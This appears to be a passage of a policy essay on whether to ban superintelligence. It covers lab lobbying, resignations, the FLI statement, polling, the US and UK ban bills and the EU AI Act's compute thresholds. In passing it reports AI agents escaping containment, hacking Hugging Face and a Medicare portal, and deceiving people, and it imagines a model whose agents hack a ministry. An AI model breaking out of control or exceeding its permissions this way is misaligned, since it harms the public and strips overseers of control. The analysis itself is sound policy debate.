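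Amodei's argument can be sound even if he stands to profit from it, but his motives matter to the third premise, because outsiders have to trust Anthropic to be careful when care is expensive. Its lobbying is the most troubling evidence on that point. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the November essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws. Common Dreams reports that the draft would also have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe.

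Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He now says that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with AI legislation. He has promised to make enacting his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will follow through, but says he would start to view it as a good actor again if it put real resources behind a strong bill.

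Representative Greg Casar thinks even that would not be enough. He wrote in response to the essay that "laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal. His objection applies even if Anthropic is sincere, because an essay cannot bind the company's competitors or its future leaders.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

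Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not be launched from a private company's internal Slack chat. His complaint is partly that the people exposed to the remaining risk never agreed to let Anthropic decide, even if it lowers the risk for everyone.

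His testimony is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but not of misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected the pressure to do so to grow. He also left before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate how powerful the technology was. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

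International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon as saying, "I can't be part of this anymore". His reason is that he doesn't want to be complicit, which would apply even if another researcher immediately took over his work.

Whether others should follow him depends partly on what would happen if they left. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. Without one, he argues, survival may depend on having people inside the companies who take the danger seriously, so urging all of them to quit is a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that losing every such employee would hurt, but doubts that a few more resignations would. He thinks helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and he rejects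 the excuse that someone else would do it.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the employee's role. A company that loses a pretraining researcher has one less person making its models more capable, but a safety researcher's work may pass to someone less careful. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned to protest against the company's safety culture. His resignation gave the public a well-informed critic, but it also removed one of the people best placed to report problems from inside OpenAI.

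### The employees' letter

In July, two months before Coxon left, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to leave time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* found this a little vague and wanted to use the time for specific projects, such as better methods of seeing what happens inside models and a well-funded group of independent auditors. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post whose author regretted missing the letter, blamed the rush on market competition and the companies' need to justify their valuations.

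A letter like this addresses the problem that individual engineers are replaceable. A company can hire someone else if one engineer refuses to work on a dangerous model, but it cannot quickly replace most of its engineers if they refuse together. The excuse that someone else would do the work is then no longer true. A public list of names also shows each employee how many colleagues share their doubts.

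But signing a letter does not oblige anyone to stop work. Employees could go further with a conditional pledge. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and could easily replace 50 of them but not 400. Each could pledge to refuse a certain kind of work, such as letting a model design its successor unsupervised, once 400 had made the same pledge. Nobody would have to give up a job over a refusal too small to affect the company, and the company would know in advance what it stood to lose.

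The July letter influenced at least what the companies' leaders said. In September, Amodei used the letter's phrase as the name of his plan and linked to the letter, and Altman quickly agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to employees of rival companies who sign the same public letter, so they may be able to call for a joint slowdown before their employers can lawfully agree on one.

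## The Statement on Superintelligence and its two conditions

The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for slower development. Nine months earlier, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a 30-word appeal for a ban. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until two conditions are met:

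- scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably";
- there is "strong public buy-in".

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The organisers sought support from across the political spectrum. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* interprets the presence of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's supporters. The statement's page gives an undated count of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list on the Future of Life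 Institute's website gives 134,015, which is probably the later count because the list also includes a declaration from March 2026. Because people chose to sign, neither total can show what most researchers or citizens think.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, the same institute had asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories. No leading company paused, and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) said a year later that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments did more. President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. These steps followed the letter, but GPT-4 alone had alarmed many politicians,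 so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, thought the 2023 letter had made people feel safe voicing their concerns. Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the letter also did lasting damage, because opponents still use it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. He refused to sign it but signed the 2025 statement.

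The 2023 letter proposed a moratorium with a threshold and a minimum length. The 2025 statement has neither, and its ban would end only when the conditions were met. A six-month pause could have ended with the danger unchanged. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar complaint about the companies' plans to pace development, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. That is too strong, since researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control such systems, but a fixed pause would end whether or not they had learned it.

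In the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, now dated March 2026 on the institute's website), Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the demand for scientific consensus but leaves out public buy-in. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, the ban would still apply until the public wanted such a system.

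### Scientific consensus and the burden of proof

The demand for consensus puts the burden of proof on developers. The argument for doing so can be laid out like this:

1. Nobody has good evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent system.
2. When evidence is lacking, the side that has to prove its case loses.
3. Governments can lift a mistaken ban, but nobody can reverse extinction.
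4. Developers choose to create the risk, expect to profit from it and hold much of the relevant evidence.
5. So developers should have to show that superintelligence is safe, and critics should not have to show that it is dangerous.

The third premise is true of humanity as a whole, though not of the people who would die waiting for treatments.

Drug approval works in a similar way, and in 2023 Tegmark wanted an AI agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without showing the government that it was safe. Now a company has to test a new drug on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and often thousands of patients. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

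Regulators can learn a lot from such trials because each patient is a separate test. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a fatal reaction, the FDA can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, since a higher risk would probably have led to at least one death. Nobody can release 3,000 superintelligent systems and count how many cause a disaster. Testers could put one contained system through thousands of trials, but it might behave differently once released.

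The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, whereas a company develops a drug before it applies for approval to sell it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". If Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most about safety once they can study superintelligence directly, the ban would block the safety research needed to lift it.

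Supporters could answer that researchers should learn as much as they can from weaker systems first. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligent system safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists might reasonably be persuaded by a combination of:

- a theory that correctly predicted how several generations of models would behave before anyone trained them;
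- methods of examining a model's internal workings that reliably found hidden goals which testers had planted there;
- containment that skilled, independent attackers had failed to break;
- several years without escapes like those of 2026.

Even this would be evidence about systems weaker than superintelligence, so the last step to it would have to be small. A government could allow development in small steps, with a review after each. The prohibition would then work much like the staged restrictions OpenAI proposed in November.

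Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a higher standard than any approved drug could meet. The FDA approves some cancer drugs that kill a few patients, because the disease would kill more. The word "safely" in the statement doesn't obviously allow for weighing benefits against harms in this way.

The statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will" be built safely. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition including the institute published in March 2026, repeats the demand but requires only consensus that it "can be done safely", according to Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. If one laboratory found a method that worked, superintelligence could be built safely. To agree that it will be, scientists would also have to trust companies and governments to use the method, and AI researchers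 have no special expertise in judging whether they would.

The signatories do not say which scientists have to agree, and many of the best-informed work for the developers. Scientists also cannot settle by themselves what counts as safe. They might all agree that the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether to take it.

### Public buy-in and consent to risk

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Aguirre said when the statement came out. He objects that developers are exposing people to a risk without their consent. But people impose risks on each other without consent all the time. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, and if drivers needed permission from each of them, nobody could drive.

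The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less passes this test, because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, most of them can drive too, and drivers must follow common rules and carry insurance. Aviation passes more easily. Passengers choose to fly, and although people living under a flight path may not have chosen the risk, it is tiny and a public authority sets the safety standards. Aguirre credits the US aviation regulator with making flying convenient as well as safe.

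For any one person, extinction risk isn't always larger than the risks we already accept. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, out of a population of some 340 million, which adds up to a risk of nearly 1% over an 80-year life. So a launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be about as dangerous to the average American as a lifetime of traffic.

Most people would still object to the launch much more strongly, with good reason. After a road death, the family can claim compensation and engineers can redesign the junction. If deaths become too frequent, voters can demand lower speed limits. None of this is possible after an extinction. People can also reduce their risk from traffic by moving to a quiet village, but nobody could move away from a hostile superintelligence. A few companies would decide to take the risk and would collect much of the early profit. Under Hansson's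 test, they would have to show that the benefits would reach everyone exposed to the risk.

"Buy-in" has to mean collective approval, because if every individual had to agree, one refusal among eight billion people would block superintelligence forever. A majority can fairly impose a new airport on neighbours who voted against it, but it is much harder to see how 60% of people could accept a serious risk of death on behalf of the other 40%. Their approval would justify launching superintelligence only if the risk were already very small and the minority shared in the benefits. Public buy-in therefore can't make up for a lack of scientific consensus. One country's voters also can't decide for the whole world. Americans, for example, are about 4% of its population.

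People also need to understand what they are approving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would not stop the company from building it. A company could win support through advertising without making anyone better informed. A referendum held after scientists had reported their findings would be better evidence of consent than a favourable opinion poll.

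One reader replied to Mowshowitz by asking whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions. Probably very few have, and requiring buy-in for every new technology would have blocked many useful inventions. But neither fire nor phones threatened to kill everyone, and the demand for buy-in is reasonable if it applies only to risks on that scale.

### Whether a majority can consent for future people

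Even a well-informed majority has a conflict of interest with later generations. Living people might accept a high risk because superintelligence could provide medical treatments that save their lives. People born in 2150 could have the same treatments if their ancestors had waited for a safer launch.

Parents may consent to dangerous surgery for a child who needs it, but not for their own benefit. If voters today are in a similar position, they may accept a risk on behalf of later generations only when waiting would be worse for those generations. That condition might be met if superintelligence were the only protection against some other catastrophe, but not if the reason for hurrying is to cure people who are ill now.

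The comparison is imperfect because the child exists, whereas future people may never be born, or may exist only because of the launch. Their lack of consent therefore cannot be the whole objection. Jonas's duty to keep humanity going avoids this difficulty, and today's voters cannot release themselves from that duty by majority vote.

Voters who keep the ban also leave their children free to lift it, whereas a decision to lift it now may be impossible for their children to reverse. This is a good reason to require more support for lifting the ban than for keeping it, as long as the ban remains open to change.

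### What the polls found

The institute released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly outperform the best humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

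Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a survey about the bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) cover the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* include questions about human survival.

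| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed controllable and safe; 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
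| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | The pace of AI development | Most want it slower; very few want it stopped |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | AI as a possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk |

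Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2025 only 30% of adults told Bryson Gillette that superhuman AI should never be developed, but a year later 68% of likely voters told Data for Progress that they supported a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Opinion may have hardened after the incidents of 2026, and likely voters differ from adults in general. But Bryson Gillette gave people several options, while Data for Progress asked whether they supported or opposed a package that also included a temporary pause, so someone who wanted only the pause might well have supported the package.

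The last two rows show a similar effect. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most homeowners are about fire, so the 73% and 33% figures may both be right. The CBS result does not contradict support for a ban on superintelligence, because people can want AI in general to continue without wanting superintelligence.

The institute's leaders have claimed more than their poll supports. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted it developed as quickly as possible. That would include the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes and others who had no clear view. The institute also presents 64% as agreeing with the statement, but only 34% chose a conditional ban, and the other 30% wanted a stricter one. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI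 advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reports the two groups separately.

Some respondents also supported policies that are hard to combine. In the same poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and slightly more wanted it regulated like software. Among people who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development even though heavy regulation was their most popular option. People often agree with whatever policy a pollster proposes, especially if they have not thought about it much.

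Of the people who scored highest on a test of knowledge about AI's current abilities, 72% wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This counts against the idea that opposition comes from ignorance. However, the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so someone who had read a lot about the dangers would have scored well.

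*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Together, the polls are strong evidence that American developers lack public buy-in, but much weaker evidence of how long the public would want a ban to last. They also cover only one country.

### Objections to the ban

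Ball mainly objected that the signatories had not said how a ban would work. He thought any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because a global body would need enormous power to enforce it. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander also defended vague statements of values, arguing that they show people how many others agree and that detailed plans can come later.

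These are good defences of signing the statement, but they do not show that a ban can be enforced. An inspector can see a child working in a mine, but an AI inspector would have to know before training began which system would become superintelligent. Lawmakers have since proposed definitions, but the campaigners use different ones. Hardin's press release sets the threshold at superiority in "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement sets it at "essentially all". Miotti uses the term for swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, scientists can never agree that it is controllable, and the conditional ban becomes permanent.

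Scientists might also never reach consensus as the statement defines it. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed the conditions were there to make the statement more acceptable to people like Ball. If scientists never agree because every promising method of control fails, the ban will have worked as intended. It would be harder to defend if the methods worked but a few prominent sceptics could not be convinced, or if regulators had forbidden the necessary experiments. A law could reduce this danger by specifying the tests in advance and requiring regular review.

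Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* supports a different objection, that a ban would be a drastic response to a remote or even incoherent possibility. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure than try to restrict access to the technology. Mowshowitz argues that a ban on superintelligence should not bother anyone who thinks it is decades away, because the ban would stop almost nothing for years.

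His answer works only if the ban is narrow. A regulator who cannot tell which training run will produce superintelligence may forbid all the largest runs as a precaution, including many that would have produced ordinary, useful models. Sceptics would then lose those models in exchange for protection against something they don't expect. But under a narrow ban, developers may build superintelligence before the regulator notices.

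### Whether narrower tools would be enough

Many signatories say that people would lose little under a ban. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry said there was no need for it "to get the most from what AI has to offer". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants powerful tools that help cure diseases to arrive quickly. If they are right, restraint would almost entirely avoid its main drawback, the loss of AI's benefits.

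The public seems to value the nearer benefits most. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The two lists of benefits were worded differently, so the gap is only weak evidence of this.

The best example of a narrower tool is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But to make a drug, researchers also have to choose the right target in the body, design a molecule that reaches it safely and test the molecule on patients. A superintelligent system might do the first two much better than people with specialised tools, but it could not do much to shorten a trial that has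 to follow patients for five years. Its advantage over narrower tools would therefore be smaller than its intelligence suggests.

"Narrower" can also mean several things. In 2024 Aguirre called for "narrow and controllable general-purpose AI systems", a much broader category than programs like AlphaFold. The 2025 statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so general models that write software and help plan experiments would remain legal. Such models could quite plausibly deliver most of the medical progress people expect in the next decade or two. It is less plausible that they could quickly give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the benefit that dominates Bostrom's calculation.

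None of the signatories quoted here estimates how much would be lost, and the answer depends on how capable the permitted tools are. The closer they come to superintelligence, the more of its benefits they can provide and the more of its dangers they share. Agents short of superintelligence might find cures quickly if they could run a research programme by themselves, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also well short of it. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a response to that attack and to the debate at the United Nations, goes further than the 2025 statement. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, to halt recursive self-improvement, and to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm.

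## Bills to ban superintelligence and the EU's AI Act

Dean Ball complained that the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had not said how a ban would work. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to supply those details. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead bans a few uses of AI and regulates the most capable models without forbidding anyone to build them. Both the American bill and the European law set a threshold for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill would require a developer that reached this threshold to stop, while the EU lets the developer continue with extra duties.

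### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar base part of their case on promises AI companies made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and has since dropped it. The sponsors want a law to hold the companies to their word. This is a good argument for a pause until safeguards exist, which is what the companies promised, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because none of them promised to stop permanently.

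The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matched human performance or could "easily be modified" to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both definitions also include systems able to disempower humanity.

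The new wording still doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed. Today's leading models probably outperform the average adult on most written tests, so the ban might cover products already on sale if "human" means an average person, but no existing system if it means the best expert in each field. The ban carries up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

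The bill also targets what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. But Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch. The difference matters because existing chat models can deceive people. A ban on every model with that ability would cover most of the industry, while a duty to monitor it would let companies keep working on the problem.

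Casar says the bill bans "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). That phrase clearly covers a model that designs and trains its successor by itself, but it is less clear whether it covers engineers who direct a model to write most of their code. Amodei's legislative principles would only delay using a new model to build the next one.

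The pause on advanced AI would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Government departments often have vacancies, so full staffing could be hard to achieve. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. Congress could reduce both dangers by setting a date on which the pause ends unless Congress votes to extend it.

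After the pause, developers would need a federal charter. They would submit plans before starting a new system, give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, and obtain approval before releasing anything to the public. The bill includes prison terms for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forcing a company to dissolve. A company could also have to hand over its technology for destruction. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

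Some employees of the companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. One candidate for such an approach is the FRONTIER Act, proposed by a Democrat and a Republican, which would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

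Neither the Senate bill (S. 5493) nor the House bill (H.R. 10538) to ban superintelligence has left committee, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if the Democrats won the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and the Democrats won both chambers. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027. It would normally need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Trump seems very likely to veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

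### Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament

The British bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems, and it defines them quite differently. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill on 8 September, and ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, drafted it.

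This definition doesn't mention intelligence, so it would cover a swarm of mediocre agents that could shut down the police and the power grid. It might not cover a system that only answered questions, even if that system outperformed every scientist. The definition therefore fits the incidents of 2026 better than the first American test does. But "circumvent" is a broad word. The agents that hacked the Australian Medicare portal arguably circumvented a human authority, and a court would have to decide whether the damage they could do was serious enough.

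Sobel's bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". According to Mondaq, these are resources or inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence, so they would presumably include advanced chips. The American sponsors use the same word to mean abilities of a finished model.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham on 11 September to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they come from several parties and include 15 former ministers. The government replied that the bill is not the right approach. It has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down an AI model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

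Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary member make a short speech proposing a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government help, because Parliament gives them very little time. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for 13 November, and Mondaq expected the bill to go little further. The bill mainly serves to put pressure on ministers.

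### The EU's AI Act

The EU bans uses of AI in Article 5 of the Act. It has applied since February 2025 and covers eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of it;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality;
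- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with some exceptions.

These bans protect living people from particular abuses. None of them depends on how intelligent the system is, so a company could build a superintelligent system without breaking any of them.

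The nearest the Act comes to regulating superintelligence is its chapter on general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The preamble to the Act lists risks that lawmakers had in mind, among them loss of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must:

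- test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model adequately against hackers and theft.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. Forkast (2026) reports that the Commission has requested information from more than 30 AI companies under Article 91. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a banned practice, the limit is 7% or €35 million.

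In July 2026 the EU relaxed part of the AI Act's timetable through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. These systems are mostly tools for sensitive decisions, such as software that ranks job applicants, and AI built into regulated products. The delays mainly help firms that use AI in ordinary products, since they do not cover the duties on the most capable models. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

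The Act has a large gap, however, because it mostly does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the activity in the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A model used only inside the company that developed it can still escape, and the Act's duties may not yet apply to it when it does.

### What a computing threshold measures

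Engineers often estimate the computing used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

nearly four times the threshold. Anyone can download this model. Under the American pause, a university that fine-tuned its copy would be breaking the law.

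Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had counted more than 30 models above the 10²⁵-operation threshold by June 2025. Crossing it is also getting cheaper. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4, one of the first models above the threshold, had cost more than $100 million. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take roughly seven million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

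The threshold also misses some capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model to use only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported scores close to those of leading American models of the time. A developer can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, which adds few or no training operations.

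Legislators use computing power anyway because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. They disagree about where to set the threshold and what should happen when a model reaches it. President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 53, an AI safety law California passed in 2025, both set it at 10²⁶ operations.

| Law or bill | Threshold | What happens above it |
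|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Development stops until the new department is ready, then needs approval |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents |
| Biden's order (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer reported safety tests to the federal government |

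A rough threshold does much more damage in a prohibition than in a regulation. If the EU wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and can ask for an exception. If the American pause includes the same model, work on it stops. So legislators who want a prohibition should set the threshold higher, or combine it with evidence of dangerous abilities. The bill's annual adjustment would help, but the secretary could make it only after the department existed, and the pause would begin before then.

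### One model under all three

Suppose both bills have become law, and an American company is training Heron, a model with 500 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training will take 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Heron will write software and help scientists plan experiments, and the company wants to sell it in the United States, Britain and the EU.

| Event | US bill | UK bill | EU AI Act |
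|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Training stops until the pause ends | No automatic effect, but the government may monitor the chips | The company notifies the Commission |
| The company wants to release Heron | It needs a charter and federal approval | Legal, unless Heron could overpower human authorities | Legal, if the company meets its duties |
| Heron designs its own successor | Banned, by Casar's account | Banned if the successor would meet the definition | A risk to assess and reduce |
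| Heron's agents hack a ministry | The department can have the dangerous ability removed | Evidence that Heron may meet the definition | The company reports the incident, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw Heron |

If the company has a turnover of €20 billion and hides the hacking from the Commission, its fine could reach €600 million. A large company might treat that as a cost of doing business, but it could not treat the loss of its charter or a long prison sentence for its chief executive that way.

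If Heron is as safe as its makers think, the EU's approach is clearly best, because scientists get a useful tool after some testing. If Heron is dangerous, the ranking of the three approaches may reverse. The EU relies on the company to find and report the danger, and fines are useless after an irreversible catastrophe. The British bill would prohibit a dangerous Heron in principle, but someone would have to recognise the danger before the model was running. Only the American bill would reliably stop Heron in time, but it would also stop many safe models.

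Each law also has limited reach. The company could move Heron's training to a country without such rules, and an American pause would not bind Chinese developers. Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a pause at home without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. The strength of the American ban therefore depends partly on whether other countries join, which is the aim of proposals for a ban by treaty.

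### What regulation costs in innovation

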